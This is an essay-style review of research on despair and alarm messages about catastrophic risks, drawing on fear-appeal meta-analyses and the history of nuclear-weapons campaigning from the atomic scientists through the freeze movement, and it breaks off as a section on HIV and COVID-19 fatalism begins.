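# Effects of public despair messages on recruitment, policy and morale in fields that study catastrophic risk

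## What a despair message is and how its effects are measured

Nuclear war, climate change, epidemics and artificial intelligence each have researchers and campaigners who warn the public about a possible catastrophe. They want governments to act and newcomers to join the work. Most of them describe a grave danger and then say what would reduce it, but some have told the public that disaster is close to certain or that it is too late to prevent it. Psychologists have studied the effects of frightening messages since the early 1950s, mostly with warnings about health, and much of what anyone can say about the effects of despair starts from that work.

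One example comes from the campaign against nuclear weapons. In a 1982 magazine article, Helen Caldicott, the Australian paediatrician who revived Physicians for Social Responsibility in 1978, asked why parents should see to their children's teeth and diet "if they're not going to survive". *Scared stiff*, a 1986 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes the line to show how irrational it is to do nothing about nuclear war, and Caldicott plainly wanted parents to act. But taken by itself, the line treats the children's deaths as settled, so a parent could just as well conclude that nothing can be done.

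### Likelihood, size and what action can change

Caldicott's sentence mixes how likely the harm is, how large it is, and how much action would change it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article separates likelihood from size. It suggests that a risk too horrible to think about may lead people to shut out their feelings, which the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton called psychic numbing, while a likely but smaller harm may more readily prompt precautions. For example, campaigns against drunk driving seem to work better when they threaten the loss of a licence than the loss of a life. The article acknowledges that the evidence for this is scanty.

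The probability of a catastrophe does not determine how much an action would reduce it. If p is the probability without the action and q is the probability with it, the action is worth (p − q) multiplied by the size of the loss, and p − q can be large or small when p is high. Suppose that a catastrophe is certain unless governments adopt a remedy that works. If the remedy always works but governments have one chance in a hundred of adopting it, the overall probability of catastrophe is 99 per cent. It is also 99 per cent if governments are sure to adopt the remedy but it works only one time in a hundred. A listener who hears "99 per cent" cannot tell which of these the speaker means. Persuading governments is worth almost any effort in the first case but achieves very little in the second.

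Psychologists use the word efficacy for beliefs about what action can do. Response efficacy is the belief that an action works, self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry it out, and collective efficacy is the belief that a group can succeed together. A forecast of near-certain doom can undermine any of these beliefs, and the speaker often doesn't say which. But people can see a danger as likely and still believe strongly in efficacy. When Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared antinuclear activists with the general public in 1983, the activists thought nuclear war more likely and worried about it more, but they were also more inclined to think that people could prevent it.

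These distinctions give three kinds of statement:

- A **despair message** is a public statement that a catastrophe is nearly certain or that action can no longer prevent it: "It is too late to stop the warming that will end civilisation."
- An **alarm message** states that a danger is grave, but leaves open or affirms that action can reduce it: "Warming on this course will kill millions, and cutting emissions now would save most of them."
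- A **conditional warning** forecasts disaster only if people follow a named course: "If anyone builds a machine far more capable than humans with today's methods, everyone will die."

A conditional warning can sound as bleak as a despair message, but it offers a remedy, which is not to build the machine. The distinction depends partly on the listener, because someone who believes that some company will build the machine regardless will hear the warning as a prediction of certain death.

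### Witte's model of fear and efficacy

A fear appeal is a message meant to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. In one of the earliest experiments, published in 1953, researchers tried to persuade ninth-grade pupils to brush their teeth. A lecture that dwelt on oral cancer and similar dangers worked less well than a much milder one, and textbooks cited the result into the 1970s as proof that too much fear stops people from acting. Later experiments gave that idea little support. Researchers shifted their attention from the amount of fear in a message to what the audience believes it can do about the danger.

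The best-known theory of this kind is the extended parallel process model, which the communication scholar Kim Witte published in 1992. Witte proposed that people judge a frightening message in two steps. They first consider how bad the threat would be and whether it could happen to them. Someone who reads that tetanus kills, but never expects to get a dirty wound, loses interest at this point. Someone who thinks the threat is both serious and personal becomes afraid, and the fear prompts them to judge efficacy, in this case whether the vaccine works and whether they can get it.

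If both answers are yes, the reader deals with the danger by getting vaccinated, which Witte called danger control. If either answer is no, the reader deals with the fear instead, by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or dismissing the person who raised it. Witte called this fear control.

A despair message, on this account, is close to the worst thing a communicator can say. It pushes the judgment of threat as high as it will go and answers the question about efficacy with a no. The model therefore predicts avoidance and denial, even among people who believe every word. (Economists have reached a similar prediction without any appeal to emotion, through models in which a person who is likely to suffer the harm anyway has less reason to take precautions.)

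### The dispute between the meta-analyses

The main evidence on Witte's prediction comes from meta-analyses, which average the results of many experiments. They usually express an effect as *d*, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores vary). If *d* is 0.29, the average person who received the frightening message scored higher than about 61 per cent of the comparison group.

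Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues (2015), in *Appealing to Fear*, found exactly that average across 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared a frightening message with a milder one, a neutral one or none at all, and measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. The team tested whether a frightening message without a statement about efficacy backfires (the strong version of the idea that fear needs efficacy) or only works less well (the weak version). Messages with an efficacy statement had a *d* of 0.43 across 92 samples, and messages without one had a *d* of 0.21 across 154. Because 0.21 is still reliably above zero, the results favour the weak version over the strong one. The team also looked for any kind of message, recommended behaviour or audience for which fear appeals did harm on average, and found none.

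Two years earlier, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) took a much less favourable view in *Threatening communication*. They included only experiments that measured behaviour and varied threat and efficacy independently, with a different group receiving each combination of high and low. Six studies qualified. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy changed behaviour only when threat was high (*d* = 0.71). They advised using threats only after pilot studies show that a programme raises efficacy.

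Much of the disagreement is about what counts as low efficacy. Tannenbaum and colleagues recorded whether a message contained an efficacy statement. But people have their own beliefs about remedies even when a message doesn't mention any. Most adults who read a warning about tetanus, for example, already know that a vaccine exists. An effect of 0.21 among people who received no efficacy statement is therefore weak evidence about people who think that nothing will help.

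The outcomes also differ. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into a single score, and experimenters measured about four-fifths of their samples on the day of the message. Peters and colleagues counted only behaviour, which is harder to change. But they had only six studies, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of threat at low efficacy.

The individual experiments collected by Tannenbaum and colleagues give mixed results on whether frightening messages need an efficacy message to work. In a 2009 study by Wong and Cappella, the frightening message left intentions almost unchanged in the low-efficacy comparison (*d* = −0.01, 277 people) and raised them strongly in the high-efficacy one (*d* = 0.81, 278 people), as Witte's model predicts. Smalec and Klingle (2000) tested messages that urged people to seek help for bulimia. The effect on behaviour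 was 1.40 when the message said asking would be easy and −0.60 when it said asking would be hard. The second result is an apparent backfire, but 22 people are too few to distinguish it from zero. In a 2009 experiment on tetanus vaccination by Ordoñana and colleagues, however, fear worked about as well without an efficacy message (0.59) as with one (0.52), perhaps because participants already knew about the vaccine.

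In 2018 Kok, Peters, Ruiter and two co-authors argued again that fear appeals rarely work, and *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* lists seven published replies. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours fear appeals, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

A later meta-analysis comes nearer to the question of despair. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated messages that say nothing about whether the remedy works from messages that cast doubt on it, which earlier meta-analyses had not done. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 people, from studies available up to September 2019, and counted only intentions and behaviour. The average effect was 0.31. It varied as follows with what the message told people about the recommended action:

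| What the message said about the action | Comparisons | People | Effect (*d*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works | 81 | 10,254 | 0.35 | 0.33 to 0.37 |
| Nothing about whether it works | 60 | 8,171 | 0.18 | 0.08 to 0.27 |
| It may fail | 17 | 1,311 | 0.23 | 0.19 to 0.28 |
| It is hard to carry out | 10 | 575 | 0.09 | −0.05 to 0.23 |
| It may fail and is hard to carry out | 8 | 543 | 0.17 | 0.07 to 0.27 |

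(The last three rows overlap, because some messages cast both kinds of doubt.)

Only the assurance that the action works made a reliable difference. Doubt about the action did not turn the effect negative, which counts somewhat against the strong version of the efficacy hypothesis but does not refute it. Bigsby and Albarracín directly compared messages that cast doubt on the action with messages that didn't address whether it works, allowing for topic and for the other efficacy information. They estimated a difference of 0.14, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.51, so doubt could do moderate damage or none. They declined to draw a conclusion from 17 comparisons, and suggested that few researchers write messages that cast doubt because deliberately lowering people's sense of efficacy seems unethical.

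The doubtful messages they quote are also mild. One warned readers that they could catch HIV even while using a condom, and another described breast self-examination as a less effective way of finding cancer. Readers of either message could still do a good deal about the risk, so neither resembles a statement that everyone will die whatever they do.

The rival camps agree closely on how much information about efficacy adds to a strongly frightening message. Bigsby and Albarracín picked out the 19 comparisons, with 2,166 people, in which experimenters had varied efficacy within a single design. Among people who received a strongly frightening message, encouraging information about efficacy raised intentions and behaviour by 0.79 over discouraging or absent information. Peters and colleagues had estimated the effect of efficacy under high threat at 0.71. Both figures are more than twice the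 usual effect of the fear itself. If the same holds for catastrophes, a speaker who frightens an audience and offers no remedy loses most of the possible effect, whether or not the message also backfires. Most of the gain seems to come from assurance that the action works. Adding assurance that the listener can manage it brought little more, although only one study in the collection had varied that belief on its own.

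The 2022 results are not fully independent of the 2015 results. Dolores Albarracín worked on both studies, and the 2022 analysis included more than half of the 2015 sample.

A greater difficulty is applying these findings to catastrophes. About 80 per cent of the comparisons in the 2022 analysis dealt with health, and about half used people aged 18 to 22. The danger was usually a personal one that individuals could act to reduce. Environmental and social topics made up only 13 samples in the 2015 analysis, with an effect of 0.24, and 11 comparisons in the 2022 analysis, with an effect of 0.06. Individuals have no protection against nuclear war comparable to a vaccine, so the relevant factor is collective efficacy, the belief that people can succeed by acting together, which these meta-analyses did not examine.

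The experiments also provide little evidence about terror. According to the 1986 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, researchers had run virtually no studies on highly fearful audiences, for good ethical reasons. The article compared the usual experiment to selling smoke alarms by describing house fires, which may work well on a relaxed householder but doesn't help someone whose house is already burning. Tannenbaum and colleagues found 21 samples that allowed a comparison of high fear with moderate fear. The difference was −0.05, with an interval from −0.34 to 0.24. Extra fear seems to add no benefit within the range that experimenters have tested, and there is hardly any evidence beyond that range.

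### Four outcomes and four kinds of evidence

Taking up a healthy habit is only a rough proxy for what despair about a catastrophe might change. Four outcomes matter more. Engagement is the attention and voluntary effort the public gives to a problem, such as reading about it, donating, joining a group or taking precautions. Policy support is agreement, usually measured by survey, that a government should adopt a particular measure. Entry into the field is measured by applications, enrolments and career choices. Morale covers whether people already working in the field feel their effort has a point, how well they cope, and whether they stay.

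A single message can move these outcomes in opposite directions. A student who comes to believe that AI will almost certainly kill everyone might tick a box in favour of a ban, which takes little effort, but decide against spending years training for research that looks hopeless. A rise in policy support is therefore not evidence about recruitment.

The best evidence on any of the four comes from field experiments that measure behaviour. Researchers randomly assign messages to people in an ordinary setting, then record what they do. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed beforehand, and recording behaviour means researchers don't have to rely on what people say they will do. Such studies are rare even for vaccination, where behaviour is easy to count. The systematic review *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* covers 54 articles,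 42 of them from 2020 to 2024. Only one of the 54 measured behaviour. In that study, Sato and Takasaki showed people a flipchart about tetanus, with or without a fear appeal, and found no difference in how many took the vaccine. The other studies generally found favourable effects on attitudes and intentions.

That contrast is why survey experiments rank lower. They also assign messages at random, so they can show that a message caused a change, but they usually record what people say they will do, not what they do. The vaccination review found stronger effects on attitudes and on how people process information than on intentions or uptake. Most survey experiments also test a single exposure and ask their questions within minutes, whereas a person who follows the news about a catastrophe may hear despair messages for years. Relying on what people say is less of a problem when studying policy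 support, because the researcher wants to measure opinion.

Correlations are weaker evidence still, because they do not show what caused what. The activists Tyler and McGraw studied may have joined the movement because they believed people could prevent nuclear war, or they may have acquired that belief from fellow activists who held it. A third trait, such as general confidence, may also have produced both.

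The last kind of evidence is testimony. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article reports that thousands of activists traced their start in the movement to one of Caldicott's speeches, but it treats these accounts as a poor guide to the speeches' effects, because most of the people who gave them had never been numb or paralysed and their activism kept their fear within bounds. Other listeners may have found the same speech unbearable and avoided the subject afterwards, and organisers seldom hear from them.

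This order ranks the kinds of evidence by how well they show cause and effect, but lower-ranked evidence can be more relevant. We may learn less about the effects of a declaration of doom from a careful trial of a tetanus flipchart than from the recollections of people who heard such a declaration. Experimenters also can't randomly assign students to years of despair messages and then count who becomes a researcher, so conclusions about morale and entry into the field have to rely on testimony more than its rank would justify.

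## Warnings by nuclear scientists and campaigners, 1945 to the 1980s

Scientists began issuing public warnings about nuclear war to Americans within months of the bombing of Hiroshima, and campaigners were still doing so forty years later. Few other dangers have such a long record of them. Most of what we know about the effects of the early warnings comes from participants and historians. By the 1980s psychologists were also surveying activists and teenagers, and a few ran experiments.

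### The atomic scientists' campaign

Many of the scientists who had built the atomic bomb thought that only international control of atomic energy could prevent an arms race. In 1946 they backed the Acheson-Lilienthal plan, a US proposal for such control. They summed up the choice as "One World or None", which became the title of a book by the Federation of American Scientists.

Nuclear scientists and campaigners set out to frighten people. The historian Paul Boyer quotes several of them in *Fallout* (1998). One veteran of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, said in November 1945 that only "the preaching of doom" could rally the public. The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago told a speaker to "scare them a little" and to add some science. The chemist Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate, began a magazine article in January 1946 with the words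 "I write this to frighten you." A Chicago radio station broadcast an account of an imagined atomic attack, after which troops sealed off the city and left the dead unburied.

Despite the talk of doom, these were alarm messages. The speeches, articles and broadcasts always ended with a call to support international control, which the scientists presented as the only alternative to extinction. "One World or None" likewise forecasts the end of the world only if nations fail to unite.

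Many thousands of Americans did as the scientists asked, studying the plan, debating it and writing to their congressmen. The main result was the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which put a civilian commission in charge of atomic energy in the United States. Physics World's *Atomic secrets and the red scare* attributes the scientists' success to their open campaigning among the public and influential politicians, but Boyer writes that the Act created only the appearance of civilian control. The scientists never achieved their larger aim, an agreement among the great powers on international control. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, and in January 1950 President Truman approved work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, a decision the public overwhelmingly supported.

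Boyer argues that the scientists convinced Americans that atomic weapons were terrifying, which helped lead most of them to decide that they would be safest with more and bigger ones than anyone else. Eugene Rabinowitch, a prominent figure in the campaign, reached much the same view in a January 1951 editorial. He wrote that the public was "half-educated" because people had learned how destructive the bomb was but not that diplomacy offered the best escape from it. He concluded that the scientists had "frightened many into abject fear or blind hatred".

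Boyer can show that public support for the arms race followed the scientists' campaign, but it is much harder to show that the campaign caused it. The Soviet bomb, the Korean War and anti-communism at home might well have turned Americans towards a bigger arsenal even without warnings like Urey's. Boyer acknowledges that outside events also weakened the scientists' movement. Still, he identifies a way warnings can fail that experiments on fear appeals rarely consider. In Witte's model, frightened people who see no remedy shut out the danger. The Americans who backed the hydrogen bomb did see a remedy and supported it, but it was not the one the scientists had in mind.

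Some contemporaries had objected to the tactic for other reasons. The physicist Niels Bohr wanted more emphasis on what cooperation could achieve. The critic Lewis Mumford warned in 1946, "The louder they shout to us, the more inaudible their voices become." David Lilienthal, who chaired the new Atomic Energy Commission, complained in 1947 that the public had heard almost nothing but horror stories, though he also had tactical reasons to promote peaceful uses of atomic energy.

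The campaign lowered the scientists' own morale, and by 1947 many were leaving politics. Boyer attributes this to exhaustion from endless speaking and writing, and to the failure of international control. Defeat seems to have demoralised them, rather than the frightening part of their message, which they had believed from the start.

### The test ban and Snow's forecast

Fear was more useful to the next campaign, which opposed nuclear testing. From 1954, Americans learned that hydrogen bomb tests were spreading strontium 90 and other radioactive material over pastures and farmland, and that it was turning up in mothers' milk. Boyer thinks this fear, which activist groups organised, played a crucial role in the 1963 treaty, in which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to test only underground. The harm was already happening, and governments could stop producing fallout by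 ending tests in the open air. This remedy was simpler and more direct than anything international control had offered.

C. P. Snow was a British novelist who had trained as a scientist and spent twenty years as a government official. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, a 1960 speech to an American audience, he said of nuclear weapons, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off." He called this a certainty and said he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

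In the speech, the line is a conditional warning, though it reads as a flat prediction when quoted alone. Snow said that governments would run some risk if they agreed to restrict nuclear arms, beginning with a ban on tests. If they did not, he said, the arms race would accelerate, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some of the bombs would explode within ten. He ended the speech by professing "an inextinguishable hope".

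Snow based the certainty on statistics. He said that if enough states made enough weapons, some would blow up through accident, folly or madness. If the yearly risk stays above some fixed level, an explosion will come eventually, but this reasoning can't tell us when. If the yearly risk is a constant r, the chance of at least one explosion in ten years is 1 − (1 − r)<sup>10</sup>. For that chance to reach 99 per cent, r must be about 37 per cent. If r is 1 per cent, the chance over ten years is less than 10 per cent. Snow gave no reason to think that the yearly risk was anywhere near 37 per cent.

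By the end of 1970 no nuclear weapon had gone off in war or by accident. Snow's forecast looks wrong even with its condition attached, because the danger he expected to cause the explosions was still there. The 1963 treaty could be said to have removed the condition, but it allowed underground tests, France and China went on testing in the open air, and the superpowers went on building weapons.

Any harm from the error is hard to identify. Snow received a peerage in 1964, six years before the deadline, so it isn't evidence of how people judged him afterwards. The campaign for a test ban won its treaty within three years of the speech. By 1970 Americans had been paying much less attention to nuclear weapons for several years, and few people had reason to check a ten-year-old prediction. This doesn't show that failed forecasts are harmless, since a forecaster whose deadline passes while the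 public is still paying attention might suffer much more.

### Caldicott and the argument about numbing

Fear of nuclear war returned in the early 1980s, when officials in the Reagan administration talked openly about fighting and winning one. Helen Caldicott became the best-known speaker of the new antinuclear movement. In town after town she described, briskly and in detail, what would happen if a small warhead exploded where the audience was sitting. People in the movement called these speeches "bombing runs", and hundreds of activists gave their own versions every week.

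Boyer heard Caldicott speak at the University of Wisconsin Medical School. She described cradling dying children, mourned in advance for those a war would kill, and compared the arms race to an epidemic, showing slides that strongly suggested the patient had little hope of survival. The talk comes closer to a despair message than anything the atomic scientists said, although Caldicott was campaigning to halt the arms race and plainly believed it was possible. Boyer found the talk powerful but came away sceptical. It reminded him of the sermons about hell he heard as a boy, which sent tearful sinners hurrying forward to be saved but left cynicism and resentment behind.

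Many activists credited Caldicott with recruiting them. But by 1984 Jane Wales, the executive director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, thought the time for the "bombing run" speeches had passed. She said the organisation realised this when someone interrupted the speech one evening to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" The following year Sanford Gottlieb of United Campuses to Prevent Nuclear War warned that courses dwelling on blast, fire and radiation left many students feeling more depressed and powerless. These are organisers' impressions, but both organisers wanted the movement to grow and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the harm.

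Peter Sandman and JoAnn Valenti reported both complaints in their 1986 Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article and offered an explanation. They started from a puzzle that Sandman, a journalism professor and activist in the movement, had described to Jones (1984) in *Nukes, the Freeze, and Public Opinion*. Large numbers of Americans told pollsters that a nuclear war was likely in their lifetime, and large numbers said they would not survive one. From these answers, Sandman estimated that half or more expected to die in one. Yet they kept saving for their children's education. When interviewers asked how worried they were, the most common answer was that they didn't think about it.

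Activists usually called this apathy, but Sandman and Valenti attributed it to psychic numbing. Sandman found a parallel at Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania nuclear power station that had an accident in 1979. Residents who felt unable to move away were more likely to think that reopening the plant would be safe. He suggested that people try not to see a danger they cannot escape.

If that is right, a frightening speech gives committed activists new energy and may startle people who have never thought about the subject, but it makes those who are already numb more afraid and more numb. Sandman and Valenti thought that by 1985 few Americans were still apathetic and many were numb, so such speeches could help far fewer people than before.

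They proposed four remedies, which were anger, love, hope and action:

- Anger at the people responsible for the arms race turns attention outward. In a study of peace activists in the early 1960s, Jerome Frank and Earl Nash had found that fear and anger were the activists' most characteristic emotions.
- Love gives people something to protect. One early experiment tried to win support for community fallout shelters, and strong warnings worked better when they concerned the listener's family than when they concerned the listener alone.
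- Hope requires a solution that people can believe in. Sandman and Valenti thought the proposal to freeze nuclear arsenals had attracted millions of people in 1982 because it offered one.
- Action can come before conviction. People who circulated petitions had noticed that passers-by were more likely to read a leaflet after signing than before. A good first step, the article advised, is easy and public, and feels effective.

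The evidence for all this was thin, as the article partly acknowledged, and even researchers who set out to scare people had only modest success. In a 1984 meta-analysis, Franklin Boster and Paul Mongeau found a correlation of 0.36 between the fear in a message and the fear in its audience. Squaring that correlation shows that differences between the messages accounted for about 13 per cent of the variation in people's fear.

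The idea of numbing is also difficult to test, because a numb person and an unconcerned one give pollsters the same answers and neither campaigns. If "I don't think about it" counts as a sign of numbness, it is hard to know what answer would count against the theory. Someone may also be inactive because they have thought calmly about nuclear war and decided that one more letter to Congress will make no difference. Sandman himself told Jones that his ideas were "still only speculations" and that he was not testing them, and he and Valenti described their central claim about fear speeches as a wager.

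### Concern and despair

The best support for emphasizing hope came from surveys. Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw found that antinuclear activists thought war was more likely than the public did, but also more preventable. The activists also scored higher on general measures of personal and political efficacy, and were more likely to believe that citizens' actions would make the difference. They tended to think that citizens had a moral duty to work against nuclear war, even though they blamed governments for the danger.

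Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman distinguished nuclear concern from nuclear despair among teenagers, using Monitoring the Future, a large annual survey of American pupils in their last year of high school. Powell (2023) explains in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter* that they defined nuclear concern mainly by how often a pupil worried about nuclear war. A pupil high in nuclear despair thought that nuclear or biological annihilation was likely and that humanity would probably not survive. According to *Nuclear Despair and Nuclear Concern among U.S. High School Seniors*, a summary of the research, the correlation between concern and despair was very low.

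Worry and despair were also associated with different traits. Pupils who worried a lot tended to take an interest in government and to believe that they could influence it. Despairing pupils tended to have low self-esteem, poor mental health and little wish to take part in politics. This is the clearest evidence from the period that separating alarm from despair matters. But it is a correlation, and it does not show what effect campaigners' messages had. A depressed teenager may expect the worst about everything, including nuclear war, without ever having heard a campaigner such as Caldicott.

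Worry about nuclear war and the expectation of annihilation both became more common among pupils. Beardslee (1986), in *Children's and Adolescents' Perceptions of the Threat of Nuclear War*, reports Bachman's figures for 1976 to 1982, from samples of 16,662 to 18,924 pupils a year. The share of boys who often worried about nuclear war rose from 7.2 to 31.2 per cent. The share who agreed that annihilation would probably be the fate of all mankind within their lifetime rose from 23.1 to 35.3 per cent among boys and from 20.2 to 36.0 per cent among girls. Most pupils in 1982 still agreed that the human race had come through tough times before and would do so again. A mass movement against nuclear weapons grew over the later part of this period despite the rising pessimism, although the pessimists and the marchers may well have been different people.

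Other researchers asked directly whether frightened people felt powerless. The table covers three surveys of young people that Beardslee reviewed; *The possibility of nuclear war*, a questionnaire study of adults; and a study of adolescents by Rudoy, Reznikoff and Geisinger (1987).

| Source | Sample | What went with greater fear, worry or sense of threat |
|---|---|---|
| Beardslee | 913 school pupils in California, 1983 | More hope that war was preventable, and better scores for self-esteem and adjustment |
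| Beardslee | More than 1,000 school pupils in Toronto, 1984 | A stronger sense of personal influence on politics |
| Beardslee | 6,851 young people in Finland | More confidence in one's own contribution to preventing war |
| *The possibility of nuclear war* | 116 American adults | A stronger belief that citizens' efforts could reduce the danger |
| Rudoy and colleagues | 270 adolescents in the American Midwest | More pessimism about the future, and more doubt that activism works |

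In four of the five studies, the people who felt most afraid or distressed also felt more able to do something. That fits Sandman's suggestion that people allow themselves to feel a fear when they think they can act on it. It would also fit a simpler explanation, that some people follow politics closely and so both worry more and feel more involved. The exception may come from what the researchers measured. The concerns Rudoy and colleagues describe include the beliefs that a nuclear war would be impossible to limit or survive, which are closer to the despair that Diamond and Bachman wrote about than to worry.

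In *High school seniors and the nuclear threat 1975-1984*, Diamond and Bachman concluded that pupils had tended to retreat to the view that nuclear war was not an imminent problem. They did not find that young people had become fatalistic over the decade. A pupil could expect annihilation within the next sixty years and still feel no need to act that year. Diamond and Bachman suggested that campaigners might have more influence by stressing how soon a war could come than by describing how terrible it would be.

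This advice is hard to follow because telling people that war is close also makes it seem more likely. Believing that annihilation is likely is half of what Diamond and Bachman counted as despair. Urgent warnings presumably help only people who also think there is still time to act.

### Experiments and *The Day After*

In the most useful nuclear study of how frightening messages affect their audience, McClenney and colleagues compared three ways of getting people to act on nuclear arms control: arousing fear, trying to strengthen their sense of efficacy, and simply giving information. Men exposed to the fear tactic were less likely to act than men who received either of the others, while women exposed to it were more likely to act. The researchers attributed the difference to the way men learn to respond to fear, which they called the "macho" response.

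If the result is real, a speech that drives away some men and recruits some women could appear to have no effect on a mixed audience. But differences between subgroups often disappear when an experiment is repeated, so this result should be replicated before anyone plans a campaign around it. The experiment also compared fear with information and encouragement, and did not test what happens when a speaker says that nothing will work.

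McClenney and colleagues also studied people who had seen a film about nuclear war and found that it had no significant effect on their psychological responses to the threat. This finding is a useful check on claims made for the most famous such film, *The Day After*, which ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983 to about 100 million people. The film follows ordinary people around Lawrence, Kansas, through a Soviet missile attack and its aftermath. It closes with an on-screen message that a real attack would probably be worse and that expresses the hope that nations will find the means to avert one, but doesn't say what those means are.

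Powell describes how campaigners worried that viewers would sink into hopelessness and tried to give them something to do. They bought advertisements for a free telephone number, posted out kits with tips on writing to Congress, and held meetings in churches and community centres. Steyaert (1985) framed this worry as a testable hypothesis that the film would make viewers less inclined to work against nuclear war, because it would frighten them without showing a clear way to remove the threat.

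The discussion ABC broadcast after the film did little to help. The presenter, Ted Koppel, asked Secretary of State George Shultz whether American citizens could do anything. Shultz replied that they could support President Reagan's policies. When Koppel asked whether there was anything else, Shultz avoided the question.

Reporters who interviewed schoolchildren that week found many who were more depressed than scared. National opinion moved very little. Powell averaged the answers to 44 poll questions from 1980 to 1991 about whether nuclear war was likely or inevitable. The share who thought so was about 40 per cent in 1982, 39 per cent in 1983 and 22.5 per cent by 1991. The questions differed in wording and time frame, and an annual average would hardly register a film shown in late November. Still, there is little sign in these figures that *The Day After* caused national despair.

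The film might also have changed more than beliefs about the likelihood of war. Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, used a better design. They questioned people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and asked whether they thought their own political actions could help to prevent a war. Their findings contradicted the impression given by reports of several opinion polls, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on the national figures.

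Ronald Reagan may have been the most important viewer of *The Day After*. After an advance screening, the president wrote in his diary that the film was "very effective" and had left him "greatly depressed". Lowry, in the CNN article *How 'The Day After' brought Americans together*, writes that it "almost surely contributed to hastening the end of the Cold War". The diary is good evidence that the film moved Reagan, but only weak evidence that it changed what he did. Unlike ordinary viewers, he could order his officials to negotiate with the Soviet Union, so he had far less reason to feel helpless.

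### What the freeze campaign and nuclear winter research changed

The movement's main demand was the freeze, a 1980 proposal by Randall Forsberg that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg is one of the few well-documented cases of someone entering the field because of alarming information. According to Baker (2018), in *The Nuclear Freeze Movement*, she took a job as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm, was shocked by the papers she read there, and went on to study defence policy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. She was moved by technical research that she read day after day rather than by a speech about the end of the world.

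The freeze campaign spread quickly. On 12 June 1982, close to a million people gathered in New York to support it. Baker reports that about 18 million Americans voted on freeze proposals that year, 60 per cent of them in favour. Californians approved their state's proposal by 52 to 48 per cent while also electing a Republican senator who opposed it.

The proposed nuclear freeze did not become US policy. Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, describes how the House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983 and Congress authorised money for the new MX missile the following week. The Senate rejected the resolution that November. The movement also failed to make nuclear weapons a defining issue of the 1984 election, in which Reagan won a second term.

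In March 1983 Reagan took over much of the freeze movement's appeal by announcing the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. The physicist Edward Teller had recommended such technology to him the year before, partly as "a uniquely effective reply" to supporters of a freeze. Like supporters of the hydrogen bomb in 1950, Reagan could agree that nuclear war was a horror and offer a different protection from it, so he did not need to persuade Americans that they were safe.

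On 30 October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan announced in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine with tens of millions of readers, that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could darken the sky and cool the land to −25 °C. He and four colleagues had calculated this effect, which they called nuclear winter, but their full study had not yet appeared in a scientific journal. He told readers that neither a home shelter nor a flight to New Zealand would save them. A box headed "Something you can do" then suggested writing to the American and Soviet leaders.

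Powell finds the remedy strikingly small compared with the threat. At a conference the next day, a member of the Indonesian parliament told Sagan that all people could do was pray and prepare for the worst. Sagan answered that they could do a lot more than pray, but did not say what. He was more specific about political leaders, who he hoped would be less likely to launch a first strike if they understood that even a successful one might ruin their own country.

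Other climate scientists soon revised the findings. By 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider were arguing that the effects would be more like a nuclear autumn, which could cause grave crop failures but probably would not extinguish humanity. The original idea remained prominent in the public imagination, but it is harder to identify a decision that it changed. The average share of Americans who thought nuclear war likely was already slightly lower in 1983 than in 1982, and Congress continued to fund new missiles.

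The larger policy change began in 1984, when Reagan's speeches became noticeably more conciliatory. The following year he called for the total elimination of nuclear weapons, and in 1986 he met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik to negotiate reductions. Baker and Maar both credit the movement with pushing him in this direction. Other historians credit Reagan's own hatred of nuclear weapons, and some doubt that the freeze campaign had much influence at all. Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and set out to end the Cold War, was another obvious cause, and there is no way to test how events would have gone without the protests.

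Even if the movement deserves much of the credit, it is hard to tell how much of its effect came from fear. Fear of war and support for the freeze peaked at about the same time, and the Reagan administration's talk of winning a nuclear war had frightened people before many of them heard a campaigner speak. Some of the freeze's appeal also did not depend on Reagan's conduct in office. In November 1980, voters in western Massachusetts approved an early version in 30 of the 33 communities that Reagan carried the same day.

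The firmest evidence comes from the White House memos that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library. In April 1982 the national security adviser, William Clark, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". An adviser warned in a strategy paper that month that it would be exceedingly difficult to neutralise the movement completely. When *The Day After* appeared, officials framed the question as how to prevent a nuclear holocaust and presented Reagan's policies as the answer, rather than trying to persuade viewers that nuclear war would be less terrible than the film. They were prepared to leave the public frightened, but they worried that so many frightened people could now vote for the freeze.

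## Experiments on fatalism about HIV and COVID-19

Psychic numbing is an emotional explanation for why people do nothing about a danger. Economists instead explain giving up as a rational response to a very high risk. They developed this idea for infectious diseases, where it is easier to test because researchers can correct people's beliefs about how easily a virus spreads and then see whether they take more precautions or fewer.

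### How giving up can be rational

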